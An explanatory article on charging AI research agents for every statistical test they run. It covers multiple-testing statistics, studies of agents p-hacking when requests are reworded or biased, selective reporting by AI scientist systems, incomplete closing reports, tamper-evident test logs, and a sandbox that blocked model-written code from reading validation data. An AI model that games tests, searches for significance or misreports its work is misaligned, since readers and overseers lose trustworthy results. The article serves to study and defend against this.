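# Charging AI research agents for every statistical test they run

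## What a p-value assumes about the number of tests

An AI research agent is a language model that plans and carries out data analysis by calling tools such as a code interpreter. Given a dataset and an open question, it can run hundreds of statistical tests and report only the one that came out significant, which makes the result look far stronger than it is. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four leading agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, and the agents reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time.

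One proposed remedy is to charge the agent for every test. Software counts the tests, and each one either raises the standard the agent's claims must meet or lowers its reward. The reasoning comes from the statistics of multiple testing, which is much older than AI and also applies to human analysts.

### A single test

Suppose a company tests a new drug for burn wounds by giving it to one randomly chosen group of patients and a placebo to another, then measuring how quickly the wounds close. The example comes from *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for trials that measure several outcomes.

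A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether data like these count against a null hypothesis, in this case that the drug has no effect on wound closure. Even if the drug has no effect, the two groups will differ somewhat because patients differ. The p-value is the probability, if there is no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the p-value is at or below a significance level α, by convention usually 0.05, the company rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant.

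The test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result for a drug that does nothing. A false negative, or Type II error, is a failure to detect a real effect. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, so a trial with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing such an effect.

People often read a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the drug is useless. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the position of the American Statistical Association, reject that reading: the number describes the data on the supposition that the null hypothesis holds, and gives no probability for the hypothesis itself. What a p-value does offer is a long-run guarantee. In the definition that Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, use, a p-value $P$ is valid if,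 whenever the null hypothesis is true,

$$\Pr(P \le x) \le x \quad \text{for every } x \in [0,1].$$

At a threshold of 0.05, a useless drug passes at most one time in twenty. This guarantee covers one test, with an outcome measure and a method that the company chose before it saw the data.

### Several tests

The company might also measure scarring, and an improvement in either scarring or wound closure would be worth having. A useless drug then has two chances to look useful. At the usual threshold, the FDA puts the risk of a false favourable result at 2.5% for one outcome, because a random difference can go in either direction and only a favourable one helps the company. The risk rises to about 5% for two independent outcomes, 7% for three, and 22% for ten.

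For an analyst who would report a difference in either direction, the risk per test is the full 5%. Each test of a true null hypothesis avoids a false positive with probability $1-\alpha$, and $m$ independent tests all avoid one with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

If none of the hypotheses tested is true, twenty independent tests at 0.05 have a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of producing at least one false positive. Sargsyan (2025) points out in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* that with a hundred tests the chance exceeds 99%. Sargsyan also imagines an automated system that tests two thousand hypotheses overnight. About a hundred would come out significant even if none were true.

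These figures assume that the tests are independent, but tests on a single dataset seldom are. Repeating the same test twenty times on the same data carries only a 5% risk of at least one false positive, and running twenty closely related tests carries a risk between 5% and 64%. Counting tests can therefore overstate the risk.

The number of tests also matters only to the extent that each test could support a claim by itself. In an example from the FDA, a company may have to show that a migraine drug improves both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Requiring both successes creates no extra false positives, but it reduces power. Two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. The FDA also asks for no adjustment for exploratory outcomes, since companies generally do not base conclusions on them.

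A p-value can mislead readers who cannot see the other tests. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for research agents, includes a scenario in which a senior scientist tells a junior one to publish only one of twelve experiments, the one with $p = 0.031$. On its own, that result is significant at the 0.05 level. But if all twelve null hypotheses were true and the experiments were independent, at least one p-value that small would occur about 31% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides 0.05 by twelve to give a threshold of 0.0042, and the result is about seven times that. Readers of the published paper cannot apply this correction because the paper omits the number of experiments.

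Wasserstein and Lazar call p-values from such selective reporting "essentially uninterpretable" and ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

### Two error rates

Statisticians call a set of tests that they correct together a family, and they have two main ways of stating how much error a family may contain. Write $R$ for the number of significant results and $V$ for the number of those that are false. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive, $\Pr(V \ge 1)$. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of false positives among the significant results,

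$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where the maximum in the denominator only prevents division by zero.

The false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate can differ greatly. If a researcher runs a hundred independent tests at 0.05, and twenty of them concern real effects that each test has 80% power to detect, then on average sixteen real effects and four false ones will be significant. About a fifth of the findings are wrong, but the family-wise error rate is 98%. A geneticist screening for candidates to study further may well accept one false lead in five, whereas a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug wants a low chance of any false claim. If none of the effects are real, every significant result is false, so both rates equal the chance of getting at least one significant result.

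Lowering either rate requires stricter thresholds, which reduce power. Suppose the burn trial has 80% power on each outcome at 0.05. If the company tests ten outcomes and applies the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 to each, its power on any one of them drops to about 50%, assuming a normally distributed test statistic. The company would need more patients to restore 80% power.

### Searching on purpose and choosing innocently

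The familiar form of p-hacking is running many analyses and reporting the favourable one, and some people do it deliberately. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), an account of agents that analyse online product experiments, describes sessions in which experimenters wanted a positive result and the agent recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days.

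This problem can arise without intent. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a test as $T(y;\varphi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\varphi$ stands for the choices in the analysis: which cases to exclude, which variables to control for, which comparison to make. Researchers avoid the problem if they fix $\varphi$ in advance, but they are fishing if they try $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_J$ and report the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither, and instead run a single test, $T(y;\varphi(y))$, in which the data guided the choice of $\varphi$, so other data would have led them to another test.

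They give the example of a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths problem when it is set in health care or the military. If the predicted pattern appeared only among men, the researcher could say that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, that women respond more to context. Either way, the analysis would look like a natural consequence of the theory.

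In the burn trial, an analyst plots ten outcomes, notices that the groups differ most on the seventh, and tests only that one. The analyst can truthfully report having run one test. But if the seventh outcome is the one with the smallest p-value, the chance of a false positive is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, the same as if the analyst had run all ten tests and hidden nine.

Gunsilius and colleagues stress that an agent, too, can invalidate a p-value just by inspecting the data or revising an analysis after seeing a result. A scheme that charges by the test would count ten tests if the agent fished through ten, but only one if it innocently chose its test after glancing at a plot.

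### Counting what an agent does

When humans analyse data, disclosure depends on them. Ron Wasserstein, in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), told researchers to record and report every decision they made about their data, including whether they had combined groups. That takes diligence, a good memory and some willingness to weaken one's own paper. The labour of analysis used to limit the number of tests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* notes that it no longer does, because an extra comparison takes an agent almost no effort.

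Agents, however, leave a record of their work. A language model only produces text, so to run a test it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the input, such as a few lines of code that compare scarring in the two groups. A separate program, the harness, executes the code and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The request and its output together are a tool call. The harness also controls which files the model can read and what it can execute. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. One continuous run, with its own context, is a session, and its log contains the messages and the tool calls, including their outputs.

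The harness runs the agent's code and returns the output, so it can copy both before the model sees the result, whether or not the final report mentions them. Another program can then extract a test log from these copies, which is a record of every hypothesis test in the agent's tool calls. One entry might be a comparison of scarring with $p = 0.41$, and the next a regression of wound closure on treatment, adjusted for age, with $p = 0.03$. Ideally, each entry identifies a full specification, meaning one complete set of choices of outcome, sample, covariates, model and test.

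Reviewers already work from such records. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they read the raw model calls and all the code that research agents had committed in two case studies, and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The records vary a good deal in quality. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test of an auditing agent on 50 claims from each of three research agents. Kosmos supplied executed notebooks and transcripts for each line of work, while a plainer coding agent left a single unstructured folder of interaction logs, code, data and figures. Reliably counting the tests in a folder like that is harder than reading through it.

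An agent can also start over, whereas a human analyst would remember the first dataset. The model itself keeps no memory from one session to the next, so Gunsilius and colleagues can rerun it from the same prompt on altered data and see whether it picks the same analysis.

### The scheme and its two forms

The proposal to charge for tests has four steps:

1. Record every test that the agent runs.
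2. Decide which of the recorded tests count towards the correction.
3. Correct for the total.
4. Report, or reward, only the claims that survive.

Suppose an agent working on the burn data reports one finding, with $p = 0.01$, and has logged thirty tests. Six checked whether the two groups were alike before treatment, and four were repeats of identical code after a crash. A reasonable rule might exclude these ten and count the other twenty. The Bonferroni threshold is then $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which the finding does not meet. The agent can still suggest testing the finding in another trial, but cannot claim it as a result.

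The first two steps require engineering and judgement, and the third is covered by a large statistical literature. In practice, all three are rarely done together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that agents now routinely compute p-values, but nothing comparable automates the decision whether to correct them for multiple testing.

The charge can take two forms. The first corrects the significance of the agent's claims, either at the end of the run, as in the example, or test by test while the agent works. Robertson and colleagues describe test-by-test procedures that start with a budget of permitted error, deduct an amount for each test and restore some of it after a discovery. Sargsyan has built software of this kind, in which a program cannot test a hypothesis without updating the budget. Correcting the significance of claims protects the reader directly,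 however the model was trained.

The other form deducts reward. Many models are trained by scoring their output and adjusting them towards higher scores, and the score can include a fee per test. If a significant finding earns one point and each test deducts $c$, one more test of a true null hypothesis brings an expected gain of $0.05 - c$, which is negative once $c$ exceeds 0.05. Rewards can change how agents handle statistics. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that fairly small models, trained with a reward for accurate p-values, beat much larger open models at hypothesis testing when the scoring required both the right p-value and the right conclusion. But calculating a single p-value accurately doesn't account for how many tests the agent ran, and a fee per test doesn't adjust the p-value. If an agent runs twenty tests and reports only the one with $p = 0.03$, it misleads its reader as much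 with the fee as without it.

Developers can also combine the two forms by rewarding only claims that remain significant after the correction. If the correction holds the family-wise error rate at 0.05 and every test is counted, an agent searching through pure noise earns a reward at most one time in twenty, however many tests it runs.

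## How often research agents search for significance

Charging for tests makes every claim harder to support, including true ones, so the case for it depends on how often agents search for significance. Gunsilius and colleagues found very high rates of false findings, but they asked the agents for a compelling finding, which is close to asking them to search for significance. Other researchers gave agents a definite question and varied the wording of the request, and the agents behaved a good deal better under most wordings.

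### Plain requests, pressure and rewording

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, search for significant results in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* They had the agents reanalyse data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Their eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result. They ran each agent ten times on every combination of prompt and paper, for a total of 640 sessions.

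*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that two agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they worked systematically through specifications and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the research design left the analyst more choices.

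The reworded request probably works because it resembles good practice. Careful analysts often rerun a regression with different covariates or a different sample to see how much the estimate changes, then report the whole range. Someone fishing for significance can run the same regressions and report only the most favourable one. To refuse, the model has to detect the fishing from the prompt's wording, but a test log would contain the same entries however the user phrased the request. If the agent ran forty specifications, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold for its preferred estimate from 0.05 to 0.00125.

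The refusals and stable estimates are still evidence against the more alarming accounts. In the ordinary sessions, the agents did not turn null results into significant ones, so a correction would have had little to remove. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) likewise describes as modest the shifts that two earlier studies found under standard or directional wording. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since Asher and colleagues ran their sessions, so a wording that got past the refusals then may not work now.

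Pressure can also change an agent's conclusion while its estimates barely change. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), an article on how well coding agents reproduce published social science, describes an experiment in which an openly confirmatory prompt raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The distribution of estimated coefficients hardly moved, but under the confirmatory prompt the agent left out its criteria for what would count as support. Correcting for the number of tests helps with this problem only if software outside the agent compares each p-value with the threshold and decides which claims pass.

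In their own experiment, Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of results and asked it to interpret them. The model didn't have the underlying data, so it could not search for significance. They ran each pairing of four prompts and four summaries thirty times, and a language model graded the 480 responses against the correct reading. In one prompt, they told the model to look persistently for any positive signal and to argue for it as persuasively as possible.

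Across all the prompts, only five of the 480 responses made a result look better than the data warranted. For a null result from 120 observations, the prompt that pushed for significance changed the tone of 90% of responses but the factual claim of none. For a null result from only 24 observations, all 30 responses got the facts wrong, mostly by being too sure that there was no effect, when a sample that small could not show whether there was one. A prompt asking for brutal criticism did more damage to a true finding, leading the model to dismiss a real effect in 29 of 30 responses.

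The grading was imperfect, since the judge marked all 29 of those responses both as factually wrong and as wrong only in tone, although its instructions reserved the tone label for responses with the right conclusion. The contrast with Asher and colleagues is still suggestive. A model that could not run further analyses almost never produced a false positive under pressure, while agents that could run them inflated their estimates once the wording changed.

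### Agents that start with a belief

An agent may also search in one direction when nobody has asked it for a particular result. Miao and colleagues chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph in the agent's instructions that stated a belief taken from the real debate. Every agent also received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and no persona told it to p-hack.

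The agents were copies of Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. Each ran ten rounds, fitting ten specifications per round and using all earlier results to decide what to try next. After the tenth round, it chose one of its hundred specifications to report. With twenty agents for each persona on each question, the experiment produced 160 reports from 16,000 fitted specifications.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost identical results. The gap between them grew steadily over later rounds. It grew again when the agents chose what to report, because the specification they chose agreed with their persona more than the average round-ten specification did. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

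The agents' recorded reasoning shows where their analyses diverged. An agent with an anti-immigration persona and one with a pro-immigration persona ran essentially the same simple regression, and both found that more immigration went with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as consistent evidence of a negative effect. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained the result and planned to control for country and survey wave. Each response is reasonable on its own, like the choices in the "forking paths" that Gelman and Loken described in human research.

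Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with people on the immigration question because 42 human research teams had already analysed the same survey data. The estimates of teams with opposing views differed by 0.028 on average, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The agents' gap was 0.020, about 72% of the human gap.

The agents differed much more than the humans in statistical significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at 0.05. The average z-statistics of the opposing human teams differed by 0.6, while those of the opposing agents differed by 5.7, so at least one group of agents must have averaged 2.85 or more from zero. A Bonferroni correction for a hundred specifications requires a z-statistic of about 3.5 in either direction,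 so it would have stopped many of these claims but perhaps not all.

To test whether analytical choices alone could produce a gap, the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The opposing agents still reached opposing conclusions. The gap between their average estimates was 0.008, two-fifths of the gap in the real data, and it can only have come from which specifications they tried and which they reported. This is good evidence of biased searching, but the gap cannot be compared directly with a false-positive rate.

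The experiment is also weak evidence of how much an agent would search on its own, because the instructions required a hundred specifications and a single final choice. The personas changed the direction of the search. The result does not seem specific to one product, since similar gaps appeared when the researchers used Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. The researchers also found similar gaps when they fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate. Newer models have since replaced both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the size of the gap may well differ in them.

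The low cost of the search is less likely to change. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a user who disliked the first report could order twenty more for under $35.

### Selection by test score

Researchers can also search for a favourable result without computing a p-value. In machine learning, they usually judge a method by its accuracy on a test set, which contains examples they keep out of training. They choose between methods using a separate validation set, so that the test set fairly measures the one they pick.

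Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a project from an idea to a written paper. The researchers invented a task that was unlikely to be in the underlying models' training data, in which the systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

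Both systems use an internal scoring mechanism to decide which experiments to report. The mechanism had access to test-set results and systematically favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even if their training or validation results were weak. Suppose ten methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a system tries each on 1,000 test examples. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 72% on average, so a paper that reports only that method will overstate its accuracy by about two points on average.

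The same audit found no sign that the systems peeked at test data during training. Luo and colleagues tested for this by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 20% flipped, a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly should score about 80%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. They also found no sign that the systems deliberately reported only flattering metrics. When the systems could choose four benchmarks out of twenty, they tended to pick those with strong published results or those near the top of the list, and avoided the ones where their own methods happened to do well. However, both systems sometimes created their own datasets or used only part of the data supplied without mentioning it in their papers.

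The two systems date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. But the selection came from the systems' software, which picks experiments by test score, and it would still do so with a better model. To correct for this, a scheme would have to count evaluations on the test set as well as conventional hypothesis tests.

### What reviewers can detect

Counting tests would be less necessary if reviewers could recognise a searched-for result from the final report. Miao and colleagues had Codex, running GPT-5.4, check a summary of each reported specification for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the pass rates of opposing personas did not differ significantly. The gaps described above come from these 137 reports alone, so obviously bad analyses do not explain them.

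Human experts were only slightly stricter. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields assessed 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI agent had produced them. Of the 40, 31 passed with at least two of their three reviewers. The reviewers often disagreed (their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), so the pass rate is a rough measure of quality. No reviewer could have detected the search from the summary, because it described one specification and left out the other 99.

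Luo and colleagues asked a language model to decide whether research by an AI scientist system suffered from flaws such as selective reporting. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve if half the cases were flawed. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The logs helped most with selective reporting, misuse of metrics and the choice of benchmarks, while the code helped with faulty implementation.

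That is a large improvement, but about one verdict in four was still wrong. A journal could use such an auditor to choose papers for closer review, but rejecting a paper on its verdict alone would be rash. Counting tests is a narrower task than judging whether research is flawed, and software can do part of it mechanically if the log is complete.

### Searching in everyday use

Some ordinary users push agents towards significance, as researchers do with the prompts they write for studies. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, which describes an agent at Meta, gives two examples from people running product experiments. One user asked whether there was any seven-day period in which the treatment was significant. Another had noticed that removing a particular date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to find valid reasons for removing it. Prompts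 like these occasionally succeeded. Like the reworded prompt that got past the refusals in the study by Asher and colleagues, the request about the date asks for a justification and does not mention p-hacking.

Searching an experiment for a good week can greatly increase the chance of a false positive. A 28-day experiment contains 22 seven-day periods. Four of these cover the whole experiment without overlapping, and if the days are independent, testing just those four at the 0.05 level gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Testing all 22 raises the chance further, but it stays below the 68% that 22 independent tests would give because the periods overlap.

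In Meta's agent, the model chooses which procedures to run, but separate code calculates every figure it reports. This guards against invented numbers and faulty arithmetic. It doesn't prevent the agent from searching over dates for a significant result, because the p-value for each week can be correct.

The Meta account mentions p-hacking advice in "a number of sessions" but does not give a rate or identify the model. Almost half of users' requests simply asked for results, so attempts to find significance may make up a small share of the agent's work. They could still matter a great deal if they are concentrated in the experiments that decide whether a product launches.

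Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, data exclusions proposed after the results were in, and attempts to extend an experiment after someone has seen interim results. Agents may look anywhere while debugging, but a launch decision should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed at the start. The audit can identify a suspect session, but someone still has to work out how much the searching weakened the evidence.

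## Recording every test in a log the agent cannot alter

An auditor needs a log of every test to work out how much a search weakened the evidence. Whether the log is complete depends on how tests get into it. The agent can report its own tests, or a program can extract them afterwards from the agent's code and output. Alternatively, the harness can be the only way to get a p-value, so that running a test also records it.

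### Tests that the agent reports

The easiest method is to ask the agent to keep a list. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent that tests changes to a machine-learning model fills in seven fields for each hypothesis, including the reason for trying it, the exact change to the code, the result, and a status of pushed, discarded or pending. Discarded ideas stay on the list, whereas a published paper would usually omit them. But if the agent never creates an entry for an experiment, nothing in the template reveals the omission.

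Agents leave out much of what they did when they describe their own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. They compared each agent's closing message with the surrounding software's log of its tool calls. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

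These figures probably understate what the messages covered, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I ran ten tests" would count as one. Closing messages are also summaries, and an agent told to list every test would presumably report more of them. Still, an ordinary final report cannot replace a test log.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, make self-reporting more formal. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives an agent a registry of hypotheses and seven tools for working with it. The agent uses one tool to propose a hypothesis, stating a testable prediction and the probability it assigns to the hypothesis being true. Other tools attach evidence, refine a hypothesis, merge several into one, change a hypothesis's status, or look up earlier entries. Each change adds an event to the registry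 without overwriting earlier ones.

The registry lets the agent revise a probability only when it attaches evidence, and a computational result counts only if the agent certifies it as trustworthy. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. If it cannot test a hypothesis further, it must shelve the hypothesis and give a reason.

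Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three problems in materials science. The task in each was to find which crystal structures are favored for a family of compounds under a fixed machine-learned model of atomic forces, and to explain why. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 registered 10 to 20 hypotheses per problem and settled or shelved all of them. The registry also preserved the failed hypotheses. For one family, the probability of a plausible electronic explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and that of a refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

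One of the problems was also given to an agent that had the same model and computational tools but planned its work without the protocol. Across three runs of each agent, the planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the agent with the protocol usually followed new evidence with an update. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for updating beliefs, and the analysis automatically counted every use of that tool that changed a probability.

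The main gap in counting tests is that the agent runs its computations with ordinary tools and then chooses which results to attach. When Takahara and Mizoguchi switched to the older GPT-4.1, in one of three runs the agent registered three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result. A reader of that registry would see three open hypotheses and no evidence. The agent also certifies its own evidence, and Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest using programmatic checks or an independent auditor instead.

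A probability of 0.97 in the registry is the agent's stated opinion, so a multiplicity correction cannot treat it as a p-value. But the registry also contains a plain statement of what the agent thought it was testing, which is often missing from code.

### Tests that a program extracts afterwards

A program can instead go through the tool calls after the session ends, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation. Many tests are easy to find because the code calls a named function and the output contains a p-value. As Gunsilius and colleagues point out, the code is also executable, so an auditor can run it again.

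Less regular code may need a language model to interpret it. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar task, extracting the analytical choices from a report and the log of its queries. The model has to separate choices stated in the report from those visible only in what the agent executed, and support them with exact quotations. Ordinary software can then search for the quoted words and reject an entry if they are missing, but this check cannot find tests that the model missed.

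A careful inventory of statistical tests can change a paper's conclusions. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) replaced its approximate count of twelve comparisons with a full retrospective list of 27. This lowered the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0042 to 0.0019, and some of the comparisons no longer passed.

Tests cannot be extracted from a record that omits them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left some tool calls it had refused to execute out of its records. A refused call produces no p-value, so this gap would not affect a count of tests. But the records looked complete, and the researchers discovered the omissions only because they had kept a separate record of the same runs.

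### Protecting a log and completing it

An agent's code can often change files in its working folder, including the log if it is kept there. A separate process should therefore write the log somewhere the agent's code cannot access.

Developers can add a hash chain to expose later edits. A hash is a short string computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so another party needs to hold a copy of the latest hash.

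None of this shows that every test reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that no auditing rule can verify completeness from a party's own log alone. Suppose a team says that its agent ran thirty tests, and the only evidence is a log that the team controls. If the agent ran thirty-one and the log omits one, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had run thirty, and its signatures and hashes are still valid.

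To support the team's claim that it reported every test, an auditor needs evidence from a point that every test must pass through and that the team does not control. Refuting the claim is much easier, because the auditor only needs to find one unreported test in an independent record.

Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain was still valid in all 28 runs. A ledger kept by a separate process revealed all 28 falsifications, because it held copies of the messages between the harness and the model, and a list of the processes started and files changed.

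In a stricter trial, with the comparison rules fixed before the runs, the ledger flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of the 84 unaltered ones. The tasks were short programming jobs, so the experiment did not measure how well anyone could pick out statistical tests from such a ledger. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the researchers audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

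A log should be independent of whomever the reader distrusts. If the only worry is the model, a log written by the harness is enough, provided the agent's code cannot alter or bypass it. But a user who badly wants a significant result may control the harness too. One possible safeguard is the model provider's stored copies of calls, which the person running the agent cannot edit. Dai and colleagues found that the provider's copies of 708 calls matched their ledger exactly.

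### Testing and recording as one operation

Sargsyan has the harness run the tests, so there is no need to search for them afterwards. In the main example, an agent tries to improve a program that classifies wines. It has five ideas, such as rescaling the measurements, and for each one it needs to know whether the new classifier beats a baseline on unseen data.

An orchestrating program, written in the language Haskell, controls the process:

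1. The orchestrator generates a fixed Python script before the model writes any code. The script determines which data the model's code receives and which statistical test will apply.
2. The model writes the missing functions, including one called `optimize`, which builds the improved classifier. The script gives this function a copy of the exploration data only.
3. The script takes the finished classifier, loads the validation data set aside for that hypothesis, and measures the errors of the new classifier and the baseline on each example.
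4. The script tests the differences. If the new classifier is no better, each difference is as likely to favour one classifier as the other. The script therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times, and the p-value reflects how often chance gives an improvement at least as large as the real one.
5. An operation called `testHypothesis`, which started the experiment, receives the p-value. It passes this and the current error budget to a function that sets the threshold by a sequential rule called LORD, decides whether the result is significant, and returns the updated budget.
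6. `testHypothesis` checks the update, including that the test counter has gone up by exactly one, and saves it. If the check fails, the program stops with an error.

The update is unavoidable because the function that decides significance returns the decision and the new budget together. Haskell's type system requires the program to pass that budget to the next test, so a programmer using the framework cannot forget it. Because the threshold comes from the budget, the program also cannot silently compare a p-value of 0.048 with the usual 0.05. Sargsyan contrasts this with onlineFDR, a software package that calculates similar thresholds correctly but does not prevent the calling code from ignoring them or never calling the package.

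The model's code also has no part in calculating the p-value, so the model cannot substitute a more lenient test. It can still run any number of tests on the exploration data. These tests don't count toward the budget, and they don't invalidate the final p-value as long as the model never sees the validation data.

### Keeping the validation data out of reach

Giving `optimize` only the exploration data doesn't guarantee this. Code the model writes can normally open any file the Python interpreter can, so it could read the validation file directly if it included the right path, even a guessed one.

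Sargsyan addresses this with a sandbox that uses a standard Linux feature to give a process its own view of the file system. While `optimize` runs, its view of the data folder contains only the exploration file. Any process it starts inherits the same view. The validation step runs later, outside the sandbox, on a classifier that can no longer change.

To test the sandbox, Sargsyan had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code under two prompts. One contained ordinary instructions. In the other, Sargsyan offered reward only for accuracy on the validation data and told the model to load any such data it could find. Both prompts included the validation file's exact location. The model wrote 50 programs for each prompt on each of two datasets, a private synthetic one and the public wine data. Sargsyan ran every program with and without the sandbox and monitored the operating system for successful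 attempts to open the file.

One of the 100 programs written under the adversarial prompt did not compile, and Sargsyan excluded it. Without the sandbox, the other 99 all read the validation file, a leak rate of 1.00. Inside the sandbox, all 99 tried to read it and failed, a leak rate of 0.00. Programs written under the ordinary prompt never tried to open the file.

The rate of 1.00 shows that the data is unprotected when a model has file access and looks for it. It does not measure how often agents cheat, because the prompt told the model to look. The rate of 0.00 is good evidence that the sandbox blocks direct reads, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined agent, because the model wrote each program in advance and could not try another approach after the first one failed.

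Sargsyan tested the sandbox separately, and the orchestrator does not yet use it, so the complete system's worked examples relied on passing only the exploration data to `optimize`. The sandbox also cannot hide data available elsewhere. The wine data come with a popular Python library, so a program could rebuild the validation set without opening the file. A scan found no program that did so, but these programs had been given an easier route. This limit would matter much less for a private clinical dataset.

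### What an entry should contain

`testHypothesis` updates a budget made up of the remaining error allowance, the times of past discoveries and the number of tests so far. These values are enough to set the next threshold, but an auditor who wants to know what the agent tested needs a fuller log entry.

| Field | What it holds | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | A hash of the data as the test receives them, after any exclusions | Detecting dropped cases and confirming that two tests used the same data |
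| Hypothesis | The effect, outcome and direction under test | Grouping related tests into a family |
| Code | The executed code, settings, software versions and random seed | Rerunning the test and recognising exact repeats |
| Output | Everything returned, including p-values and error messages | Computing the correction and checking the agent's report |
| Time | When the test started and ended, and its place in the sequence | Applying corrections that depend on order, and checking whether the hypothesis came before the result |
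| Session | Identifiers for the session and the agent | Combining tests from restarts and from several agents |

The data version helps reveal changes that the agent does not mention. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that when an experiment is hard to run, an agent may silently use a smaller dataset or fewer training steps. Suppose one log entry for the burn trial covers 200 patients and the next covers 180. The hashes differ, and the code shows how the other 20 were removed. A hash of the original file would be the same in both entries if the code removed the patients after loading it.

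Recording where each setting came from also helps. *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (2026) describes a harness for imaging experiments that records whether each value came from the researcher, the description of the experiment, a laboratory default, a look at the data, or a trial of several values. The last two sources are warning signs that the data may have guided the analysis, which is the problem Gelman and Loken described.

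### Crashed and abandoned runs

If code crashes before producing any output, the agent has learned nothing about the effect, so there is no reason to charge it. Sargsyan's orchestrator treats such a crash as "no result" and leaves the error budget unchanged. It has the model rewrite the code up to a fixed number of times and abandons the hypothesis if the code still fails.

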